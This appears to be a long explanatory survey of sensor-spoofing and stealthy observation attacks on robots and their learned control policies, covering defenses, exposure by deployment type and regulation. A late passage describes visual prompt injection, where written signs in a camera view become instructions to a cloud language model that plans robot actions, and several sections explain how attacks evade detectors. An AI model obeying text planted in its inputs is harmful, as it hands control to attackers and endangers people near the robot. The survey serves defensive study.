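An alarm is useful only if the robot can do something safe afterward. A warehouse robot can stop, but a drone that cuts its motors falls, so newer systems try to keep the vehicle going. PID-Piper, published in 2021, runs a second, learned controller that takes over during an attack. Its developers, including Dash and Pattabiraman, report that vehicles completed 83% of their missions under attack. DeLorean, a later system from the same group, identifies the attacked sensors and replaces their readings with estimates based on data from before the attack.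 These estimates get worse with time, so they suit a safe landing better than a long trip.

If a delivery robot stops at every alarm, an attacker could block it by setting off the alarm on purpose. This would take a much cruder signal than steering the robot.

### Attacks that look statistically normal

Detectors do well against the attacks that most experiments on learned policies use. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) gave simulated agents a detector that combined a learned model of normal motion with a cumulative-sum alarm tuned to a false-alarm rate of 3%. It caught standard observation attacks almost every time. In these attacks, the attacker chooses each false observation for the damage it does, so the sequence rarely looks like real motion.

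Franzmeyer and colleagues then asked what an attacker could still achieve if the false observations had to look statistically normal. In their example, an agent starts in situation A one-third of the time and in situation B two-thirds of the time, and must choose an action that suits the situation. An attacker who always reports the wrong situation makes A appear twice as often as it should, so a defender who counts how often each situation appears will eventually notice.

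A subtler attacker reports B whenever the truth is A, and reports A half the time when the truth is B. The agent then observes A one time in three, just as it would without an attack, so no detector that relies on these observations alone can do better than guess. But the observations are wrong two times in three, and the agent's average reward falls from 1 to 1/6, compared with 0 under the cruder attack.

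In larger problems, the attacker can allow a small statistical difference in exchange for more damage. The researchers measured this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. In four simulated control tasks, including a one-legged hopper and a running cheetah, the detector rarely caught attacks trained with a limit on KL divergence. These attacks did less damage than standard ones without a detector, but more when the researchers counted every detected attack as a failure.

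Ten people who watched videos of the two simplest tasks recognized the standard attacks as suspicious with high accuracy. They accepted the illusory attacks almost as often as they accepted normal motion, but with only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two.

Illusory attacks require a lot of access. The attacker has to know how the robot and its surroundings behave and falsify all the data the detector uses. A single sensor that the attacker hasn't tampered with could expose the false sequence of observations. The researchers therefore recommend better detectors and hardware that protects the observations.

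Even a good detector can be impractical when attacks are rare. If the 3% false-alarm rate applied to each trip of a delivery robot, and one trip in 10,000 came under attack, a detector that caught every attack would still raise about 300 false alarms for every real one. The operator might soon start to ignore the alarms.

In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) derived more general limits for systems that steer by camera images together with other sensors, such as an IMU. They proved that under certain conditions an attacker can force such a system out of its safe region while no detector can reliably recognize the attack.

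The system's own instability matters most. If a controller balancing a pole misses a small tilt, the tilt grows by itself. An error that grows by 10% per control step turns 1 mm into about 12 cm after 50 steps, so the attacker only has to hide the growing error from the controller. This makes drones and walking robots more exposed than a stationary arm. Wheeled robots fall in between, because an error in their position neither grows nor shrinks by itself, which is why the attacker in the 5 cm/s example had to keep increasing the false shift.

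Khazraei and colleagues find that the faster a controller normally returns a nonlinear system to its intended state, the better an attack can stay hidden. This is probably because traces of the attack's start fade sooner.

These results assume that the attacker knows exactly how the system moves without control and can generate convincing false images. The attacker may also have to falsify other sensors so that they agree with the camera. The attack is harder to detect if the attacker can keep an accurate estimate of the system's true state. Without that estimate, an attacker of a nonlinear system has to trade a larger effect against a lower risk of detection. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a robot that doesn't meet them could still be vulnerable.

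### Training the policy to react less

Detectors are best at catching large changes, so the policy itself has to withstand small ones. One way to help it do so is to average its responses to many noisy copies of an observation. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' simulations, this improved performance under attack by 61% when the attack budget was small, but by only 15% when the budget was four times as large.

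Policy smoothing builds the protection in during training. The training objective subtracts a penalty from the reward:

reward − λ × (largest KL divergence between the policy's actions with a true and a false observation)

The search for the largest divergence covers all false observations within the budget, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Smoothing makes the victim respond more similarly to observations within the budget, so the attacker has fewer actions to choose from. But a policy that barely reacts to a false shift of 3 cm also barely reacts to a real one, so smoothing can make the policy worse at its task.

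Yamabe and colleagues reduce this cost by applying most of the penalty early in each episode. Their method, Time-Discounted Robust Training (TDRT), multiplies the penalty at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. It rests on a bound they prove for any behavior the attacker might want:

(attacker's gain)² ≤ C × Σₜ γᵗ × (average KL divergence at step t)

C is a constant that depends on γ and on the largest reward the attacker can get per step. The defender doesn't need to guess the attacker's goal, an advantage over defenses that only protect the victim's reward. However, the bound gives later steps less weight, partly because it also discounts the attacker's later gains. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, step 100 has a weight of 37% and step 500 less than 1%. An attacker who wants a robot to crash at the end of a long trip wouldn't discount the crash this way.

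The table shows the highest score any of six attacks achieved on the attacker's task, so lower scores are better for the defender. "Adversarial training" here means training the policy against an adversary trained to minimize the policy's reward.

| Attacker's task | No defense | Adversarial training | Smoothing | TDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,505 | 4,270 | 485 | 482 |
| Open window | 566 | 586 | 272 | 254 |
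| Close drawer | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4 | 4,860 |
| Open drawer | 1,556 | 1,158 | 403 | 378 |
| Close faucet | 3,409 | 4,108 | 1,559 | 1,789 |
| Open faucet | 3,031 | 4,383 | 1,763 | 1,942 |
| Press handle | 4,726 | 4,302 | 1,888 | 1,928 |
| Pull handle | 4,268 | 532 | 10 | 7 |
| Lock door | 2,043 | 1,020 | 478 | 487 |
| Unlock door | 3,421 | 3,277 | 787 | 691 |

TDRT almost eliminated the window-closing attack but gave no protection against the drawer-closing one. Perhaps even a policy with a narrow range of actions can close a drawer, because that only takes a push in roughly the right direction. Smoothing without the discount did stop the drawer-closing attack, but that policy scored only 2,156 on its own task, compared with 4,237 for TDRT.

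Without an attack, TDRT's reward was on average 28% higher than ordinary smoothing's across all ten tasks. Yamabe and colleagues conclude that TDRT doesn't compromise the original task, which slightly overstates the result. On the two door tasks, policies trained with TDRT earned 2,769 and 3,680, compared with 3,845 and 4,690 for policies trained without a defense. TDRT also doesn't guarantee that a better attack would fail.

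Adversarial training raised the attacker's best score in four of the ten tasks. It trains the policy against an adversary that tries to lower its reward, but an attacker who wants the robot to close a drawer may use quite different false observations.

Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked "safe" controllers trained with six robust training methods. The best of three smoothing variants cut a simulated car's violations from 96.8 to 0.8 per episode. The same variant cut a drone's violations from 65.6 to zero, but the drone's reward without an attack fell from 1,137 to 553. Another variant left the drone with almost no reward, so the researchers excluded it.

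Adversarial training, including training with random noise, increased the drone's violations under attack from 65.6 to between 108 and 259. It reduced the car's violations under attack only from 96.8 to between 65 and 72. Against random noise, the same training cut the car's violations from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, so a manufacturer that tested only with random noise would have concluded that the defense worked. Fan and colleagues tested one trained policy per combination, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

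A simpler defense, training cars with a different algorithm, worked surprisingly well on another task. These cars drove more slowly and scored 721 to 794 instead of 853, but they committed no violations under small and medium attacks. Under the largest attack, they committed between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the original car. They kept further from the limits, which left room for error regardless of its cause.

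The researchers also tried spoiling the recordings the attacker learns from. This had no consistent effect, and on one drone task it made the attack up to 25 times as damaging.

### Retraining on disturbed images

Lu and colleagues retrained VLA models, which control robots using camera images, on data, 30% of which contained simulated camera attacks. The table shows how often OpenVLA, the most fragile of the four models, completed its simulated tasks under medium-strength attacks, averaged over four sets of tasks.

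| Attack | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 74% |
| Laser blinding | 53% | 70% |
| Light projection | 42% | 45% |
| Electromagnetic color stripes | 43% | 62% |
| Electromagnetic image cut | 4% | 16% |
| Laser color stripes | 24% | 68% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0% | 44% |

Retraining helped most where the disturbed image still contained the necessary information. A model can learn to ignore colored stripes, but if an attack removes the part of the image that shows an object, training cannot recover that object. The other three models were more robust before retraining, and their success rates under medium attacks mostly stayed the same or rose afterward.

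Lu and colleagues retrained and tested the models on the same six kinds of attack, so the results don't show how the models would handle other kinds. They also tested the retrained models only in simulation. Since their earlier simulations had underestimated the damage camera attacks did to the real arm, the improvement might be smaller on the real arm.

### Choosing for the worst case

A robot can also allow for false data when it chooses an action. It keeps a set of all true states that fit its recent observations and its own movements, rather than taking the observation as true. For each possible action, it looks up the worst result over that set, then picks the action whose worst result is best. If moving right would be worth +9 in one possible position and −10 in another, while waiting would be worth +1 in both, the robot waits.

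*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tested whether this rule was needed during operation or only in training. Q-learning estimates the future reward of each action in each state. The new method used the worst-case rule to collect training data, but in operation it acted on the estimates in the ordinary way, which takes less computation. Under attack, it did about as well as ordinary Q-learning, so most of the protection came from using the rule while acting.

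In CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task with a top score of 500, an ordinary policy's score fell to 291 under random noise and 300 under a simple attack. When the researchers added the worst-case rule without retraining the policy, it scored 500 in both cases.

The rule can make a robot too cautious. On a 25-square grid with one bomb, ordinary Q-learning scored about +7 without an attacker. The worst-case agent averaged −687, because in most episodes it wandered until the 1,000-step limit rather than risk going near the bomb. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that the attack budget of one square was too large for such a small grid.

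The computation took 2 to 34 times as long as an ordinary decision, but at most about 1 millisecond, which is fast enough for a robot that acts 20 times a second. However, the CartPole version tried only two values for each of the four numbers in the observation, or 16 combinations. The same approach would need 2³⁹ combinations for the 39 numbers in Meta-World, far too many to check at every step. The rule also protects only against false shifts within the assumed budget.

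### Authenticated messages and second sensors

Message authentication tries to keep false data out altogether. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from each message, and the receiver checks that the code matches. If someone without the key changes the message, the code no longer matches. Each message also needs a counter or time stamp, or an attacker could record a genuine position and resend it later.

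Authentication confirms who sent a reading but doesn't check whether it is true. If sound shakes a gyroscope, the robot's software will sign the false rotation reading like any other. Dash and colleagues similarly point out that encrypted communication and memory isolation don't stop physical tampering with a sensor.

Hardware redundancy, meaning extra sensors for the same quantity, deals better with such false readings. If three sensors report positions of 2.00, 2.02 and 5.00 m, taking the middle value gives 2.02 m, and the false reading has almost no effect. With only two sensors, the robot can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is wrong. The sensors should also work in different ways, because a false satellite signal reaches all the satellite receivers on a drone at once.

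| Point of entry | Authenticated messages | Redundant sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings and sensor | No protection | Protection if the attacker can't deceive most of them |
| Wiring | Protection only if the sensor itself signs its readings | Protection if the sensors use separate cables |
| Middleware | Protection against outsiders, but not against a hijacked program with a valid key | Little protection if all readings cross the same open network |
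| State estimator and policy input | No protection against code already running there | Protection only if a separate computer compares the readings |
| Motor commands | Protection against outsiders | No protection |

Access control can narrow the gap in the middleware row by limiting what each program may publish, but a supplier's object-tracking program could still publish false data about the object.

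Researchers have begun to extend authentication to physical signals. Europe's Galileo satellites started an authentication service for civilian users in 2025, which makes navigation data harder to forge, although an attacker may still be able to record and rebroadcast genuine signals. Some lidars similarly mark their own pulses, but Sato and colleagues' roadside laser could deceive one of these too.

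The evidence that extra cameras protect VLA models is weak. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, the three models that used several cameras withstood camera attacks better than OpenVLA, but they also differed from it in other ways. On the real arm, which had two cameras, those three models still failed in most trials. A second camera may help little if the model has learned to depend on both and has no rule for discarding a bad image.

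An intruder with full control of the main computer can bypass any check that runs on it. A separate safety controller with its own scanner and connection to the brakes would keep working. It can prevent a collision, but usually only by stopping the robot, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who wants the robot to stop.

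## Exposure by type of deployment

A delivery drone flies over streets where anyone could set up a transmitter. A factory arm works behind a fence and measures its position with sensors inside its own joints. The same attacker would have very different chances against the two, and five questions account for most of the difference:

1. Can strangers get near the robot's sensors?
2. Does one sensor decide alone?
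3. Does a learned policy act on the data without an independent safety check?
4. Can outsiders reach the software over a network?
5. What would an attacker gain from making the robot do something specific?

An attacker needs only one way in, so the answers don't add up to a score. If a robot accepts commands from anyone on an open Wi-Fi network, keeping its sensors out of reach does little to protect it. A second sensor helps against someone with a laser but much less against an intruder on the main computer. An independent safety check can limit the injuries attackers cause, but it doesn't keep them away. The question of what an attacker would gain matters most for targeted attacks, since anyone who only wants to stop a robot usually has an easier way to do it.

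### What a safety controller can prevent

Many industrial robots have a safety controller, a separate computer or circuit that can stop the motors whatever the policy outputs. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1, covers protective stops, which halt the robot when a safeguard detects a person or an open gate. It also covers functions that limit speed and force, keep the arm within a set space, or maintain a minimum distance from people. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* mentions fences, safety scanners and light curtains as possible safeguards. A safety scanner sweeps a laser across the area around the robot, and a light curtain is a row of beams that triggers a stop when something interrupts one of them.

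A simplified formula gives the minimum distance:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's travel before it stops

Suppose a person walks toward a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot approaches at 1 m/s. The safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds and braking takes another 0.4 seconds. In that time the person covers 0.8 m and the robot 0.3 m, so the scanner has to trigger the stop while they are at least 1.1 m apart. This calculation doesn't use the policy's observation, so the robot would still stop if an attacker replaced that observation with an image of an empty room. To cause a collision, the attacker would have to falsify the scanner's reading or the speed reading that the safety controller uses.

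Engineers design these functions mainly against faults. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, written by an Analog Devices engineer who served on the standard's committee, gives the new reliability target as at most 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 258 years of continuous operation. This target is little help in judging the risk of attacks, which don't occur at random. The previous edition also required redundancy by default, while the new one accepts a single channel with good self-diagnosis if it meets the target. Self-diagnosis is good at finding a broken sensor but may miss a believable false signal. Some future robots could therefore lack a cross-check that also made attacks harder.

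Safety functions also fail to prevent many harms. A hospital robot can take medicine to the wrong ward without exceeding its speed limit. A robot arm can spoil a product while staying inside its permitted space. A driverless car that stops for a nonexistent wall may hurt nobody, but it blocks the road, and a protective stop would block it too.

### A fenced arm with joint encoders

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in operation in 2024. Many work behind fences, and ISO assumes in any case that the public can't enter the workplace. Most of these robots follow a fixed program.

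Suppose a fenced robot arm applies sealant to car doors. Each joint has two encoders, one for the motor controller and one for the safety controller, and opening the gate in the fence triggers a protective stop. A stranger can't get near the encoders. Someone inside the plant might be able to tamper with their readings, but would need to get close to the arm or interfere with its power cable.

If an attacker shifted the base joint's reading by 1 degree, sealant applied to a door 1 m from the joint would be about 17 mm out of place. But if the safety controller stops the arm when the joint's two encoders disagree by more than half a degree, a false reading from one encoder can displace the sealant by at most 9 mm. That may be enough to make the door leak, but it doesn't endanger a worker on the other side of the fence. If the worker opens the gate, the arm stops regardless of either encoder's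 reading.

An attacker would more plausibly get in through the plant's network or a maintenance technician's laptop. An intruder on the arm's controller could make the sealant land in the wrong place by rewriting the program, or by changing the calibration so that both encoders still agree. If the intruder could also change the safety controller's settings, the 9 mm limit would no longer hold, so those settings need separate protection.

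An attacker might gain from causing a small defect in thousands of doors, because it could cost a manufacturer far more than a stopped production line. The sabotage only works if nobody notices it early, which is a reason to falsify sensor data as well. Attackers have done this to other kinds of machines. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, played back recorded normal readings while it changed how the centrifuges ran.

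Targeted manipulation of a fenced robot arm would more plausibly cause a hidden quality defect than an injury. The attacker would need access to the software, and would probably use false readings to hide the manipulation rather than to steer the arm.

### Warehouse robots

In July 2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot. Many of its robots carry shelves across floors that people normally stay off, and navigate by reading codes on the ground. Other warehouse robots share aisles with workers. MiR's manuals describe laser scanners that stop the robot when a person enters a protective zone that grows as the robot speeds up.

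Because the zone depends on speed, a wheel speed reading that is too low could make the zone too small. The designer therefore has to protect the speed reading as carefully as the scanner. These scanners usually cover a single horizontal plane close to the floor, so they can miss a forklift's raised fork or a shelf that sticks out at head height. Robots often have cameras as well to detect such objects, but a camera that helps with navigation isn't necessarily part of the safety system.

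Strangers rarely get into a warehouse, but an employee, contractor or delivery driver could move a floor marker or put a box in an aisle. A thief would find it more useful to send a particular shelf to a particular place, and the easiest way to do that is probably to change the order in the fleet's management software. The network flaws in MiR's robots offered a similar shortcut. A successful intruder could cause wrong deliveries all day without triggering a scanner.

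### Teleoperated surgical robots

About 9,900 of Intuitive's da Vinci surgical robots were in hospitals at the end of 2024. In an ordinary operation, the surgeon sits at a console in the same room and watches a camera image from inside the patient. A computer scales down the surgeon's hand movements, filters out tremor, and moves the instruments. No learned policy chooses the movements, so most of the simulated attacks in the literature don't apply.

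The surgeon can catch errors in the instruments' position readings by watching the video. If an instrument drifts to the left, the surgeon sees it and compensates. This works only if the video is genuine and arrives on time. An attacker who could shift or delay it might cause a wrong cut even though every command came from the surgeon.

Strangers can't approach a surgical robot's sensors in an operating room, so an attacker would more plausibly use the hospital network or a long-distance connection. Remote operations are still a small part of robotic surgery. The published attack on the Raven II research robot also targeted the connection, but it altered commands instead of video. An attacker might want to harm a particular patient, but extortion seems to be a more common motive for attacking hospitals, and an extortionist only needs to keep the robot from working.

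Stopping a surgical robot isn't always safe. Instruments that freeze inside a patient may do less harm than ones that keep moving, but the surgical team then has to remove them and continue by hand.

### A drone that relies on satellite positioning

About 800,000 drones were registered in the United States in 2025, not counting many small ones that hobbyists fly unregistered. Drones use layers of controllers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the low-level controllers that keep a drone stable depend heavily on the IMU and run about 400 times a second in PX4, an open-source autopilot. High-level controllers, which follow the route, run 100 to 250 times a second.

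A drone that receives a false satellite position stays level and flies smoothly toward the wrong place, so satellite spoofing is well suited to steering it. Sound that shakes the IMU disturbs the drone's balance and is more likely to cause a crash.

Suppose a delivery drone flies at 15 m/s toward a customer's garden, and an attacker wants it to arrive 60 m further east. By then, the reported position has to be 60 m west of the true one. The drone's state estimator compares satellite positions with the IMU's accelerations. Assume that it treats mismatches of up to 0.02 m/s² as ordinary sensor error. The false shift can then speed up at this rate for half the available time and slow down for the other half:

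shift = acceleration × time² / 4

60 m = 0.02 m/s² × time² / 4, so time ≈ 110 seconds

In 110 seconds the drone covers more than 1.6 km. The attacker has to keep the false signal on it for that whole distance, either with a powerful transmitter or by following the drone. With a less tolerant estimator, one with a limit of 0.005 m/s², the attack would take twice as long and the drone would cover about 3.3 km.

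At cruising height, this drone depends on satellites alone for its horizontal position. A second satellite receiver doesn't protect it against false satellite signals. Neither does a geofence, which keeps a drone out of forbidden areas, because it normally uses the same satellite position. An air-pressure sensor can reveal a false altitude, but it can't detect a horizontal shift.

Near the ground, the drone can be required to find a printed marker with its camera before it releases the package. If an attacker has diverted it to the wrong place, it won't find the marker, so this inexpensive check results in a failed delivery instead of a theft. The attacker could put out a copy of the marker, so the drone should look for one that is unique to the customer.

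A delivery drone relies on a single sensor that an attacker can reach, and nothing independent limits where it goes. An attack doesn't require the drone to have a learned policy or a network flaw. Most attackers lack a good reason to try, since someone who wants the package could wait near the customer's garden. The effort is more likely to be worthwhile for an army, or for a guard who wants to keep drones away from a prison or an airfield.

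An outsider has much more scope to cause a chosen movement in the drone than in the fenced arm. In these examples, the false data moves the arm's tool by up to 9 mm and the drone by 60 m. The arm also has a gate and a safety controller that work without the attacked sensor, while the drone is protected only if its designer added a check at the destination.

### Road vehicles

Most cars on the road still have a driver who watches where the car is going and can override it. Driverless fleets are much smaller. Waymo's recall in December 2025 covered just over 3,000 vehicles, although its fleet may have grown since. According to Zhang and colleagues, self-driving cars usually determine their position by satellite or by comparing sensor data with a detailed map. Because their position has to be accurate enough to identify the lane, they rely heavily on combining data from several sensors. They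 also track other road users and predict their movements, which ground robots and drones often don't do.

Strangers can get within a few meters of a driverless car's sensors on any street. They can also follow the car or choose a spot on its route. But the car normally navigates with more than one sensor, so steering it along a chosen path from outside is difficult. Making it stop is much easier, as activists showed with traffic cones. Stopping the car at a chosen place might be enough for a robber or kidnapper.

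Access through the network would probably be more serious than a laser at the roadside, because an intruder in the company's servers might reach the whole fleet, while a laser affects only the cars that pass it. The intruder could influence many cars by falsifying a shared map, without sending any of them a driving command. This would work only if the servers did not check where the map data came from, and no public case shows that this has happened.

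### Robots that walk

The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Four-legged robots are more common, but both are much rarer than industrial arms. Many legged robots of both kinds use a learned walking policy, which reads the IMU and joint encoders and controls the motors to keep the robot balanced.

An industrial arm can usually stop safely by braking its joints, but a humanoid that cuts power to its motors may fall on someone. A separate safety controller can limit the humanoid's speed or keep it away from people, but stopping it suddenly is not always safest. Because a small falsification of its tilt reading can make a humanoid fall, independent checks are more important for humanoids, but also harder to design.

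These robots work at trade shows, on patrol, and on university campuses, where strangers can often get close to them. Even so, the published flaws in Unitree's robots make the wireless connection the most plausible route of attack. An intruder who gained root access would not need to deceive the balance sensors to make the robot walk somewhere or to see through its cameras. False balance data would mainly be useful to someone who wanted a fall to look like an accident.

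### Robots at home

The IFR put sales of consumer robots at about 20 million in 2024, most of them for household chores such as vacuuming. False sensor data could make a vacuum miss a corner, but the size and speed of these robots limit the harm they can do. A 4 kg vacuum moving at 0.3 m/s has a kinetic energy of about 0.2 joules. A motorized wheelchair that weighs 150 kg with its user has about 170 joules at 1.5 m/s, more than 900 times as much, and false sensor data could drive it down a flight of stairs.

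*Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems* (Elsayed, 2026) compares voice assistants with robots that help older or disabled people. The attackers it considers include someone nearby who manipulates sounds or images, and someone who gets in through another insecure device in the home. The second route is easy to overlook because a family may update its robot but forget an old smart plug on the same Wi-Fi.

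In the threat model, the robot's operating system and logged-in users are trusted. But the operating system can be compromised, since security audits have found household robots that gave root access to outsiders. A logged-in user may also be the attacker, such as a relative or former partner who still knows the password. Elsayed's framework doesn't include tests or incidents, so it is better evidence of which problems are possible than of how common they are.

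Strangers have more to gain from access to a robot vacuum's camera than from steering it. Assistive robots give attackers a stronger motive for targeted harm because a particular person depends on each robot. The most plausible attacker may be someone who already has access to the home.

### Policies that run on remote servers

Large VLA models need more computing power than many robots carry, so some robots send their camera images to a server and receive movement commands in return. There is no reliable public count of these robots, and many are probably still in laboratories or trials. Encrypting the connection would stop someone who merely listens in, but not an intruder on the server.

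Nagaraja and colleagues analyze a related design in which a language model in the cloud writes a plan and a nearby server turns it into commands. The robot keeps its own sensors, state estimator and controller. In one of the attack chains they trace, the system converts something in the camera image into an instruction for the language model. An attacker could therefore give the model orders by writing them on a sign, a technique called visual prompt injection.

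Placing written instructions in the scene is a simpler way to choose a robot's behavior than using an optimized patch. The attacker can describe the desired behavior in words and doesn't need a copy of the model or write access. The attack depends on the model treating text in the scene as an instruction, which a well-designed system should prevent. The paper traces how such an attack could spread through the system but doesn't measure how often it would work.

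Nagaraja and colleagues also find that no independent step checks whether a plan makes sense before it reaches the motors. A speed limit wouldn't replace that check, because a robot can stay within it whether it is bringing a glass of water or pouring it over a laptop. Designers could limit what the robot may do in each place or ask a person to confirm unusual actions. They would also have to consider that one compromised server might control hundreds of robots.

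### What the rules require

Four sets of rules cover much of this ground, but none of them appears to prescribe a test with falsified sensor data.

| Rule | Main coverage | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of falsified data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cars, trucks and some other road vehicles | In force | Names spoofing and sensor tampering; requires tests of the manufacturer's countermeasures |
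| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products, with exceptions for vehicles and medical devices | Reporting duties in force; full application in December 2027 | Requires a cybersecurity risk assessment |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines, including industrial robots | Applies from January 20, 2027 | Requires protection against foreseeable malicious attempts that create a hazard |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Published; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Requires a cybersecurity risk assessment |

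UN Regulation 155 comes closest. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists false satellite signals, interference with sensors, and the use of a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. The manufacturer must consider all these threats, protect the vehicle against the relevant ones, and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of the protection. Approval authorities must refuse to approve a vehicle if the manufacturer hasn't done this. They also test samples themselves, focusing on high risks. But the regulation doesn't specify how strong a false signal the vehicle must withstand, so two manufacturers could test against very different attacks.

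Some of the listed countermeasures fit sensor attacks poorly. Against interference with wireless systems or sensors, the regulation recommends security controls on systems with remote access, which would not stop a laser attack on a sensor. If the listed measure isn't sufficient, the manufacturer must choose another. Against false satellite messages, the vehicle must verify that messages are authentic. According to the meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a representative of the engineering association SAE argued in January 2023 that this example should wait until manufacturers had deployed the technology widely.

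The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026) lists passenger cars, goods vehicles, and certain trailers and automated quads as the vehicles the regulation covers. The United States doesn't apply the regulation, so robotaxis on American streets don't have to comply with it. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they include common safety requirements and a shared way of validating vehicles.

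The Machinery Regulation will have the greatest effect on factory robots. Under Annex III, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation. Machines whose behavior can evolve through learning must stay within their defined task and movement space. They must also record their software's safety-related decisions, which could help investigators recognize false data. These rules concern hazards to health and safety, so a robot arm that meets them could still be used by an intruder to spoil products.

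A European standard, EN 50742, will give manufacturers a way to meet the security requirements. It was in its final vote in October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. Manufacturers will rate how exposed each safety function is, how capable its attackers might be, and how much time they would have. The measures IBF Solutions describes, such as signed software and protected messages, mostly keep intruders out of the machine and offer little help when a genuine sensor reports a false measurement.

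The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to cause mistakes. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a law that took effect in July 2026 moves the AI Act's high-risk requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until August 2, 2028 to write the details. If the Commission keeps the provision on manipulated inputs, makers of robots with learned safety functions will have to address such inputs directly.

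The Cyber Resilience Act addresses the open access that audits have found in many robots. According to Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025), the Act requires products to come with a secure default configuration. A robot that ships with ROS 2 security switched off would be hard to reconcile with this rule. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a tailor-made product, so the exception shouldn't cover a standard model such as the Go2 EDU, even if its buyers want open message channels.

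The Cyber Resilience Act won't quickly make older robots more secure. It applies in full from December 11, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that products sold before then are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them.

Reporting duties already apply to older products. They began on September 11, 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The act's text on EUR-Lex gives manufacturers 24 hours to send a first warning after learning of a severe security incident or the active exploitation of a flaw in their product. The reports go to authorities and affected users, not automatically to the public, but they could show how often intruders reach robots in actual use, which published research can't. They will reveal less about attacks with lasers and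 false satellite signals, because a manufacturer may not regard vulnerability to these attacks as a flaw in its product, or may never hear about them.

Industrial arms have the most detailed safety standard, even though strangers can rarely reach them. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes airborne, medical and consumer robots from ISO 10218-1, along with service robots in places open to the public. Other standards cover some of these, but operators of robots that work among strangers can't rely on the fence and trained staff that ISO 10218-1 assumes.

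### Documented and inferred exposure

| Deployment | Documented | Inferred from the design |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced industrial arms | Researchers altered an arm's calibration; flaws in motion servers allowed code to run on controllers | Hidden product defects, with false readings to delay discovery |
| Warehouse robots | MiR robots exposed their message channels and had default passwords | Chosen wrong deliveries; moved or copied floor markers |
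| Teleoperated surgical robots | Researchers altered commands to a research robot | Altered or delayed video during a long-distance operation |
| Drones | False satellite signals made a test drone descend; armed forces interfere with satellite signals on a large scale | Diversion of a commercial delivery to a chosen place |
| Road vehicles | A roadside laser hid a pedestrian from a moving car's lidar; traffic cones stopped driverless taxis | A chosen stopping place; false map data for a whole fleet |
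| Legged and humanoid robots | Researchers gained root access to several Unitree models | A fall at a chosen moment that looks like an accident |
| Home and assistive robots | Strangers drove vacuums and spoke through them | Targeted harm to a person who depends on an assistive robot |
| VLA models on remote servers | Light, sound and printed patches affected VLA-controlled arms in laboratories | Written signs that act as commands; one compromised server that controls many robots |
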